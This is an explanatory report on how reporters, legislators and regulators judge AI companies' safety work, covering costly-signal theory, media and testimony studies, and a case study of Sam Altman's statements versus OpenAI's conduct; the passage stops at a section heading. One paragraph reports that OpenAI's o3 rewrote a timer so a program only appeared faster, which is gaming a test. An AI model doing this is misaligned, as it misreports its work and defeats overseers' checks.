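# How journalists and policymakers judge whether AI companies are serious about safety

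## What outsiders can see of an AI company's safety work

Safety work at an AI company means finding out whether a model could cause serious harm, and preventing that harm. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. They protect it from theft, train it to refuse some requests, and advise the executives who decide on its release. The work matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few people outside the industry could check this work even if companies gave them full access. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the US government tried to catch up.

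Journalists, legislators and regulators have to judge this work from outside, and most of their evidence comes from the company they are judging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the access independent assessors had at the end of 2025. Most had the same access to a model as any ordinary user. The few who had more usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they examined and what they published. Readers of the public material often cannot tell under what conditions a test was run, or whether somebody softened a bad result. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing exactly how a model might help someone carry out a poisoning would also help poisoners. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they stand to benefit from demand for more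 of them. Their description of current access is still the most detailed available, and it makes it hard to have much confidence in companies' assessments of their own safety.

Time is the other constraint. A reporter covering a launch has hours, or at best a few days, and a legislator's aide has a dozen other issues to handle. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published a 244-page document on the testing of its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Reading it at two minutes a page would take about eight hours, not counting calls to people who might disagree with it.

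### The documents and the testers

The 244-page document was a system card, which some companies call a model card. A developer issues one with a model to report how it tested the model and what it found. A safety framework is a more general document in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from all its models. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own a preparedness framework. Some companies also write risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the current dangers from their models.

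System cards vary a good deal. Brundage and colleagues found that some mention outside testers without naming them, and that many leave out the methods. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examines how much an outsider could verify, not the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) offers policymakers three questions: what exactly does the company claim, what did it test, and do the two match? The guide deals mainly with claims about ability, but the questions work just as well for claims about safety.

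Pre-deployment testing is done before a model's release, by the company or by outsiders. Two outside testers recur in the cases that follow. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government body that tests frontier models. METR is an American non-profit that studies, among other things, how much a model can do without human help. Both depend largely on companies' willingness to give them access. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes reports that lobbying had cut the period from 90 days.

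Voluntary testing can still turn up problems a company would rather not have found. Brundage and colleagues credit the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding problems that developers fixed before launch. Separately, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and the model instead rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast. OpenAI published this finding in its own system card, according to ARI's *Reward Hacking* (2025). The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also illustrates how reporters usually learn of independent findings through the company.

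### Six signs that stand in for the work

Outsiders cannot directly observe the quality of a company's safety work, so they rely on proxies, visible signs that stand in for it.

The easiest proxy for a company's seriousness about safety is what its leaders say they believe about the dangers of AI, because their words are quotable and they make the decisions. The size of a safety team and its share of the company's computing power appeal because they are numbers, and because chips used by a safety team can't be used to build the next product. A signed pledge, or voluntary commitment, gives a reporter a text, a date and a list of names to come back to. Published safety frameworks are far more detailed than pledges and read somewhat like regulation, so they look like something a company could be held to.

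Insiders' accounts attract journalists because insiders have seen the work and often take a risk by talking about it. People with no time to examine the evidence use reputation as a proxy, adopting a judgement that others seem to have made already.

Any of these may be accurate. In this report, a substance gap is a documented difference between what a company's safety claim led outsiders to believe and what the company did.

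### Who has to decide, and what they can compel

A journalist has to decide whether to repeat a company's claim, how much doubt to express about it and whether to keep investigating. No law requires the company to answer a journalist's questions, so journalists rely instead on sources, leaked documents and the threat of an embarrassing story.

Legislators decide whether existing law is enough. Committees in the US Congress can hold hearings, take testimony under oath and subpoena documents, but in practice the majority party controls those powers. In August 2026, after a run of security incidents at AI companies, Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, as members of the minority, they could write to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to ask for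 hearings, and send the companies 23 pointed questions in letters that could not force them to answer.

Regulators decide whether a company has broken a rule, and they can force it to answer questions. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that comes before any lawsuit. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, cited a person familiar with the inquiry who said each demand was more than 50 pages long. The agency wanted marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. Both are relevant because the agency's authority covers unfair and deceptive conduct, and showing deception means comparing what a company told people with what it did. On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled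 users about the safety of its chatbot.

The European Union has gone further, at least in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can demand documents, examine a model directly, and order a company to reduce a risk. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the office can also examine source code and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May, before the powers applied, Christoph doubted that the office had the staff to use them well.

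Reporters have less power than regulators to get information from an AI company, but they usually judge its safety work first. By the time a regulator has the company's documents, reporters have been describing the company as careful or reckless for years, mostly based on indirect signs.

### Costly signals

Scholars of international relations have long studied a similar problem: a government that promises to defend an ally may be bluffing, and its rivals cannot observe its private deliberations. Their standard answer is to look for costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off, either immediately or if it backs down. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this approach to AI. Helen Toner also sat on the board of OpenAI, whose chief executive,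 Sam Altman, reprimanded her over the brief.

CSET lists four mechanisms from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by when the sender incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next.

Tying hands means promising something in public so that breaking the promise will hurt. Anthropic's safety framework is an example, but in early 2026 the company softened the framework's central commitment, Axios reported. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained in remarks quoted by The Next Web that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A public promise constrains a company only as much as customers, staff or governments are prepared to punish a retreat.

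A sunk cost is one that the sender of a signal incurs up front and cannot recover. Anthropic incurred this kind of cost when its staff spent time testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not put on general sale, and writing 244 pages about it.

Installment costs are those the sender of a signal must pay later, in one payment or many, whether or not anyone challenges the sender. CSET's company example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude and forgo the revenue. Quek points out that a sender who has announced a series of payments may stop making them, and may need a separate penalty to keep paying. Multi-year budgets for safety research have this weakness.

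Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can offset them later by following through. One example from CSET is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow. Outside review is similar. When OpenAI had third parties review its safety work for the model gpt-oss, it immediately took on extra work and some risk of embarrassment. If such a review goes well, the company can make up for this by gaining customers' trust. Brundage and colleagues expect full audits to help with government contracts and insurance too. A careless developer would do the same extra work and get a bad report.

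Quek also tested how people respond to each mechanism in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does follow-through change the cost? | Average rating at cost 0 / 2 / 10 |
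|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who backs down pays | 4.45 / 4.18 / 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | 3.42 / 2.99 / 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00 / 3.85 / 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: a sender who follows through recovers the cost | 3.11 / 4.04 / 4.95 |

The wording differed between experiments, so the meaningful comparisons are within each row. A small cost made a threat no more credible than no cost at all, except where the sender could earn the cost back. With installment costs, even the large cost made no statistically significant difference compared with a costless threat. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of those who read the costless version found the threat credible, which is perhaps the most telling result. These were members of the public judging imaginary countries, and an experienced reporter may be harder to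 convince. Still, people seem fairly willing to believe statements that cost the sender nothing.

### How cheaply could a careless company do the same?

A sign is informative only if it costs poor performers so much more than good ones that imitation is not worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in 1973, and *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies it to misleading environmental claims by companies, a case close to this one. Decommissioning a coal boiler meets the condition, but endorsing a voluntary framework does not, because a polluter can sign as easily as any other company.

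A little algebra makes the condition usable. Suppose that a name for being careful is worth *B* to a company, in customers, recruits and lighter regulation. Producing the sign costs *c*. If the company later goes back on it, outsiders notice with probability *p*, and the company then loses *L*. A company that does not care about safety, and means to break its word from the start, will still send the sign whenever

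*B* > *c* + *pL*.

A sign of safety work, such as a public pledge, separates careful companies from careless ones only if it costs a careless company more than it gains by looking careful, counting the risk of a scandal, and costs a careful company less than that gain. That can happen, because a careful company would have done much of the testing anyway and does not expect a scandal. The chance that a breach will be exposed tends to get too little attention. If a pledge is so vague that nobody could show a breach, that chance is close to zero, and the severity of the potential scandal hardly matters.

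The test for each sign in the cases that follow is how easily a company that does not care about safety could produce it, and what that company would lose by going back on it. An executive can easily warn about the dangers of AI. Giving an independent tester early access to a model, with the right to publish whatever turns up, is much riskier for a careless company because it no longer controls the bad news. Brundage and colleagues write that in a market without signs of this second kind, responsible developers bear the higher costs of safety, while less cautious ones make similar claims and spend less.

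The test measures how much a sign can prove. It cannot show that a company is careless, because a sincere warning is as easy to issue as an insincere one. A broken promise also doesn't show that the company was bluffing when it made the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which is about states, points out that the standard theory treats the sender's intentions as fixed, although leaders change and so do their aims. It also warns that a sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the sender later stands to gain. Both points apply to companies too. A few months of lost sales meant something different to Anthropic at the time of the first Claude, when it was small, than they would to the company that Axios reported at a valuation of $380 billion in early 2026.

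Two of the six proxies, former employees' accounts and reputation, need the question put differently because the company does not send them, or not on purpose. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) contrasts explicit commitments with the "natural" signals that an organisation gives off in its ordinary work. What a former employee tells a reporter is closer to a natural signal, and the question becomes what the employee stood to lose by talking and how easily the company could have kept them quiet. Reputation builds up from all the other signs, including those that are easy to send, and people who rely on it seldom know which ones went into it.

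## What studies show about whom reporters and lawmakers rely on

Researchers who study how outsiders learn about AI companies mostly count the people news articles quote, the witnesses committees call, and the evidence agencies receive. These counts show whose account of a company was easily available to a reporter or legislator forming a view, but it is much harder to tell from them whether anyone believed it.

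### Who speaks in AI news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), an early study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's announcement of the results, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied a third of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice as many as academia and six times as many as government. (The announcement calls the third a share of articles, but a later review by Nielsen, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, calls it a share of unique sources, which fits the comparisons better.) Brennen pointed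 to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting as part of the background.

The study predates ChatGPT, and the articles it examined covered smartphones and running shoes as well as the companies that now build frontier models. A year later, the Reuters Institute looked at which AI scholars appeared in the news and found no statistically significant relation between a scholar's academic citations and news mentions. Reporters do not seem to have chosen experts for their standing among other researchers.

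Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The rest came from government, academia, civil society and elsewhere. The sample covers one American newspaper over three months, and Barakat does not give the number of articles, so the finding does not establish that industry's share has doubled since 2018. A high share is also hard to interpret, because it includes both executives' boasts at product launches and the replies that reporters normally quote when they expose a company's lapse.

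Barakat's observations about wording may matter more here than the percentages. The newspaper tended to call industry insiders "AI experts", but it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Some articles also cast companies as heroes and villains, with Anthropic and OpenAI as one such pair. Barakat did not count how often this happened, but such shorthand could spread a reputation for safety.

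Other evidence is mixed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 analysis of 1,000 articles in which companies were by far the most quoted sources and no civil society voice was in the top 25. They also coded 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for industry influence over regulation and found 249 instances. One of their categories is "ethics washing", where a company presents itself as a guardian of safety but doesn't act like one, which is close to what this report calls a substance gap. But they coded the conduct that the articles described, and they say they did not try to measure how much influence companies actually have.

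By contrast, the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found the coverage more critical and nuanced than earlier work had suggested. One of the three papers was again the *New York Times*, so a newspaper can evidently quote the industry heavily and still be sceptical of it.

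### Who speaks to lawmakers and regulators

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and at one point puts its share at ten of sixteen. The paper's appendix, which lists 21 witnesses, supports a weaker claim. It lists eight as technology industry only, three as combining industry with academic or ethics research, and two as having left the industry. The other eight were academics, media executives and lobbyists, and a state official. Industry's share was between 38 and 62 percent, depending on whether the five witnesses with mixed or past industry ties are counted.

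Of the eight industry witnesses, five came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA, and the other three ran companies that testified about election deepfakes. A senator who wanted to know how carefully OpenAI tested its models would have learned little from most of them.

Leach argues more broadly that senators adopted the industry's view of AI and often dropped its qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This example offers some support for the argument, but another counts against it. Leach pairs an NVIDIA executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor. Booker used it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker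 could not have borrowed it from the executive's remark. Senators and executives clearly shared some assumptions about AI, but the transcripts cannot establish who got them from whom.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments sent to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but they offered less evidence than other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses and about eight times as many research articles, while civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that includes both technical reports and company blog posts. A link to a company's own safety framework would probably count as a website, and the study's method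 of detecting self-citation works less well for websites than for papers.

So a regulator who reads the comments has plenty of evidence from outside the companies. Tran and colleagues did not measure what regulators do with it, but they cite two earlier studies of rulemaking in general. In a survey, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An analysis of 854 federal rules found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the instances where an agency cited a comment.

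### What policy experts say about company influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who follow the policy process closely for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviews were about regulatory capture, which the paper defines as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI.

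| Channel | Interviews that named it, of 17 | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame which risks matter and offer their own practices as a model for rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers depend on company money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise favourable examples |
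| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to technical expertise and to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events and close ties with journalists |

Several of these channels involve the proxies. On agenda-setting, interviewees mentioned Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. One think-tank leader thought companies used such announcements to persuade policymakers that they were building the technology thoughtfully, and said they picked out examples of their own responsible conduct to make regulation look less necessary. On status, an employee of a European think tank said that elected officials liked being near "the cool tech CEO" and might echo that person's views. Executives' statements would then influence officials for reasons that have little to do with what the executives give up or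 risk by making them.

These interviews are the closest thing to direct evidence that the proxies work on policymakers, but the evidence is weak. Only two interviewees had worked for Congress, one as a current staffer and one as a former staffer. The rest were describing other people's thinking. The list of channels may also have prompted some of the answers, and the researchers did not choose interviewees at random. Wei and colleagues are careful about these limits, and they add that self-regulation can be beneficial and that most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The two congressional staffers also said that news outlets could be "super anti-tech".

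According to figures collected in the same paper, industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry. If these figures are right, companies make up a larger share of policymakers' private conversations than they did of the Senate's witness lists.

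### A model of the press as regulator

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI would be safer if reporters judged companies well. They used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when people copy the most successful ones. They had real episodes in mind, such as Apple's response to a 2019 report in *The Guardian* that its contractors were listening to recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in.

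In the model, each developer makes either a safe product or an unsafe one. Making a safe product costs the developer an extra *c*, and each user who adopts a product brings its developer *b*. Users gain from a safe product and lose from an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two news outlets. The careful outlet charges its readers, investigates developers, and correctly identifies whether a developer's product is safe with probability *q*. The careless outlet is free and is right half the time.

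A simple condition follows from these payoffs. Only readers of the careful outlet treat safe and unsafe developers differently, so only they reward safety. If they make up a share *r* of all users, a safe developer wins a fraction *q* of them and an unsafe one wins 1 − *q*. Safety therefore pays when

*r*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With the paper's standard values (*b* = 0.4, *c* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9), at least about 31 percent of users have to follow the careful outlet for safety to be worthwhile. If the outlet's accuracy (*q*) drops from 90 to 70 percent, the required share doubles to about 63 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, safety would not be worthwhile even if every user followed the outlet.

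The researchers then let the populations evolve. When they started from an even mix of strategies, safe development broke down if safety cost more than about 0.25 or good reporting more than about 0.35. Below those levels, the populations tended to cycle. Good reporting made most products safe, so users stopped paying for reporting they no longer seemed to need. Unsafe developers then spread until users went back to the careful outlet. The outcome also depended on the starting mix. Of about 1.17 million mixes, 38.6 percent ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. Populations could escape that state when the researchers added some random changes of strategy.

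The researchers chose the value of *q* rather than measuring it, so these results don't show what reporters do or how accurately they judge companies. A reporter who relies on a sign that a careless company can easily copy will have a *q* not far above one half. It could even be below one half if good publicity leads the reporter to favour careless companies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they left out biased outlets and readers who follow several sources. They also count only harm to a product's own users, whereas much of the safety work on frontier models aims to protect other people. The model is useful mainly as a warning that press scrutiny can fail when the press is only moderately accurate, and that successful scrutiny may reduce the demand for it.

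### Advice to policymakers

Stanford HAI's September 2025 guide aims to make policymakers' judgements more accurate. Its three questions rest on a distinction between a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, and a construct, which they cannot, such as intelligence. Companies often test a criterion but advertise a construct. The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65 percent. A high score shows that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but it is weaker support for a claim about specialised science in general and very little support for one about general reasoning.

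To decide how broadly a result applies, the guide suggests asking whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established measure, and captures what it is meant to capture. It also suggests asking whether the result would hold in other settings and what would follow from relying on it.

Safety is also a construct. If a company reports that its model refused 99 percent of a set of requests for help with making weapons, that supports a claim about those requests. It doesn't show whether the model would refuse a cleverly disguised one, and no test of the model can show whether the company would have postponed the launch after a bad result.

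The advice is sound, but neither the guide nor the other studies described here show that any legislator, aide or regulator has used it. The guide reports no trial with policymakers and describes its own scoring of GPQA as subjective.

### The measurement nobody has made

None of these studies measures how much weight reporters or legislators give to each proxy. The researchers did not ask technology reporters how they decide that a company is careful, or test whether a signed pledge impresses a Senate aide more than a large safety team does. Researchers could test this by asking reporters and aides to rate invented companies whose descriptions differ in one proxy at a time, much as Quek did with threats between imaginary countries. The ratings would still be reactions to a page of text, whereas reporters and aides form real judgements of a company over years of calls, leaks and lunches.

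The argument therefore has to rest on cases. In a case, we can see which sign people pointed to at the time, what they took it to mean, and what a reporter, a court or an auditor later found. We cannot use cases to estimate how often each sign misleads, because they exist only where somebody went back and checked, and people are more likely to check when they suspect something is wrong. Companies that kept their word may therefore have gone unreported.

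## Sam Altman's testimony and public statements on safety

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has warned about the dangers of AI since 2015, the year he helped found the company. In a blog post that year, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI #16*, he wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity in pursuit of some other goal, without caring much about people either way. Such warnings helped OpenAI hire researchers long before Altman testified to the Senate. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the *New Yorker*, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the scientists most able to build advanced AI were among the most frightened of it, so Altman's alarm made a good recruiting pitch. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

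### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath at the first of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him calling government intervention "critical" and suggesting licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability. He proposed that a US or global agency issue the licences, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (PBS News, 2023). In a clip reposted by Hygonews, he told Senator John Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before release and that independent auditors should check the results. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency, so Altman was asking for more regulation than at least one other large company wanted.

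He also said, "Before releasing any new system, OpenAI conducts extensive testing," and added that the company brought in outside experts for reviews and audits and had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its latest model. Anyone with the right documents could check these statements. Calling for licensing was much less risky for Altman, because only Congress could act on it and nobody could accuse him of breaking a promise if Congress did nothing.

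When senators pressed Altman on his pay, he said he earned only enough to have health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. "I'm doing this because I love it," he added. A chief executive without shares has less to gain from a rushed launch, so the answer made his warnings look disinterested. But he didn't mention that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI's directors were later surprised to learn this, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. Owning it is also different from owning shares in OpenAI, so his answer may still have been accurate.

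Senators and reporters responded well to Altman. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called him "very constructive" about the pitfalls of AI before he testified. GeekWire saw a "marked contrast" with earlier technology leaders because Altman invited oversight and said it should fall mainly on the few companies able to train such models, including his own. MediaWell, a research site, compared the hearing with the much tenser one that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta faced in 2018, and noted that Zuckerberg had also asked for regulation.

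### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Five weeks later, *TIME* published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023) showed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had sought to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, then a draft. The main document was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022. The draft law put the heaviest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI did not want its general-purpose models in that class.

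| Subject | Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | OpenAI to EU officials, September 2022 | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under the strictest rules | Those above a threshold of capability | Not general-purpose models such as GPT-3 by default | Not necessarily: GPT-3 could fall below the threshold |
| Checks before release | Tests that a model must pass | Freedom to update a model for safety reasons without a long official assessment first | Partly: the request covered updates, not new models |
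| Who does the checking | An agency and independent auditors | OpenAI described its own safeguards and appeared to suggest they were enough | Yes |

OpenAI made two other requests that have no close counterpart in the testimony. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its output could pass for a human's, and to rely on labelling instead. It also asked them to exempt some uses in hiring and teaching, such as drafting a job description or an exam question.

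The comparison is less damning than the headline. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the eight months between the white paper and the testimony, so Altman could honestly have come to think that stricter rules were necessary. OpenAI hinted at this in its reply to *TIME*, saying that EU policymakers had asked for its views, that the Act had since "evolved substantially", and that the company had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities.

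Two later episodes make a simple change of mind harder to believe. On 31 March 2023, less than seven weeks before the hearing, an OpenAI employee told Commission officials that "learning by operating" was very important. The phrase meant releasing models and adjusting them in response to public use, which a licensing agency would not normally encourage. In May, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, although he soon withdrew the remark.

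Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, who read the white paper for *TIME*, summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did omit the language OpenAI disliked and gave powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents are much stronger evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of its influence on the law.

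Someone who had heard only Altman's testimony would have expected OpenAI to support the outside checks that legislators were writing in Brussels. The documents that *TIME* published do not show it doing so. This is a gap between the testimony and OpenAI's political conduct, but it isn't direct evidence of how well the company tested its models.

### The dismissal and return

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff threatened to leave and, along with Microsoft, the company's main investor, pressed the board to take him back, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. He returned within days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

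The board gave the public no examples of the lack of candour, and a popular guess was that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. Reporters also looked at Altman's quarrel with director Helen Toner over her CSET brief, *Decoding Intentions*. The *New York Times* reported that Altman had complained to colleagues that the brief criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. In an email, he called the brief dangerous to OpenAI at a time when the FTC was investigating the company. Toner defended the brief as academic work. Altman evidently cared a good deal about how careful OpenAI looked to a regulator, but this doesn't show whether the company was careful.

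Toner gave her own explanation in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she denied that a technical advance had scared the board and said that Altman had for years withheld information from it and misrepresented events, "in some cases outright lying". She said he had not told the board about important decisions in advance, including the launch of ChatGPT.

By then the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the affair, and Altman had rejoined the board in March 2024, as Gerut (2024) reported. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. That finding does not address Toner's complaint, which was about honesty. Outsiders cannot examine the review's reasoning because the firm produced no written report.

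### The New Yorker investigation

On 6 April 2026 the *New Yorker* published a 16,000-word article by Marantz and Ronan Farrow, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* They interviewed more than 100 people, spoke to Altman many times, and read two sets of private papers. According to Tech Brew, these were memos that Sutskever compiled in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, and over 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei made while he led safety work there.

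The papers are good evidence of what two senior colleagues thought at the time. One of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of Altman's habits, and the first item is "Lying". Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Both men now run rival companies, but neither did when he wrote these words. The papers are weaker evidence that each incident happened as described, because Sutskever was building a case for removing Altman and Amodei was quarrelling with him. Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in either set. Many of the incidents were petty, and the case against Altman depends on how many there were.

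Documents can also contradict each other. Notes from a board meeting on OpenAI's move to a partly for-profit structure show that one director, Holden Karnofsky, voted against it, but the official minutes, which OpenAI gave the magazine, record an abstention.

Most of the evidence about what the board heard on safety reviews is recollection. An employee told Tasha McCauley, then a director, about a "breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, recalled that the review was "completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that the version was GPT-4. It also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial"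 enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

A month after the article appeared, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a third account in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) also quotes her describing him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Murati may be biased because she has since founded her own AI company, but lying under oath could have had serious consequences for her, so her account deserves more weight than an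 anonymous quotation, though less than the safety board's own records would.

The India release must have come before Altman's 2023 testimony, because it used an early version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 was already on the market when he spoke. Microsoft ran the release, so his statement about what OpenAI does before releasing a system may have been literally true. A senator who heard it would still have concluded that no version of GPT-4 had reached the public before its safety review was complete.

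OpenAI's charter publicly promised, in its "merge and assist" clause, that the company would stop competing with any rival that came closer to building human-level AI safely, and would help that rival instead. The article reported that Amodei put this clause at the top of his safety demands while negotiating Microsoft's investment in 2019, and Altman agreed. Amodei then discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He recalled that Altman denied the provision existed even after Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. The provision is in the contract, so its existence is much less open to dispute than the conversation about it. The article also reported that a safety team that was promised a fifth of OpenAI's computing power had received one or two percent.

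Altman disputed some of the accounts, said he could not recall others, and attributed part of the pattern to his dislike of conflict. He was vague about safety. "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff," he told the reporters, adding that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When they asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, a company representative replied that it was "not, like, a thing".

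An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon disagreed, writing that the alignment team, which works on making models do what people intend, was one of the company's largest research programmes and among the best supplied with computing power. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise scathing about Altman, accepts that the company does a fair amount of this work, though he thinks it inadequate for much more capable systems. If roon is right, anyone judging OpenAI by its chief executive's words would have underestimated its safety work in early 2026, after overestimating it in 2023.

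### From "does not slow us down" to a call for limits

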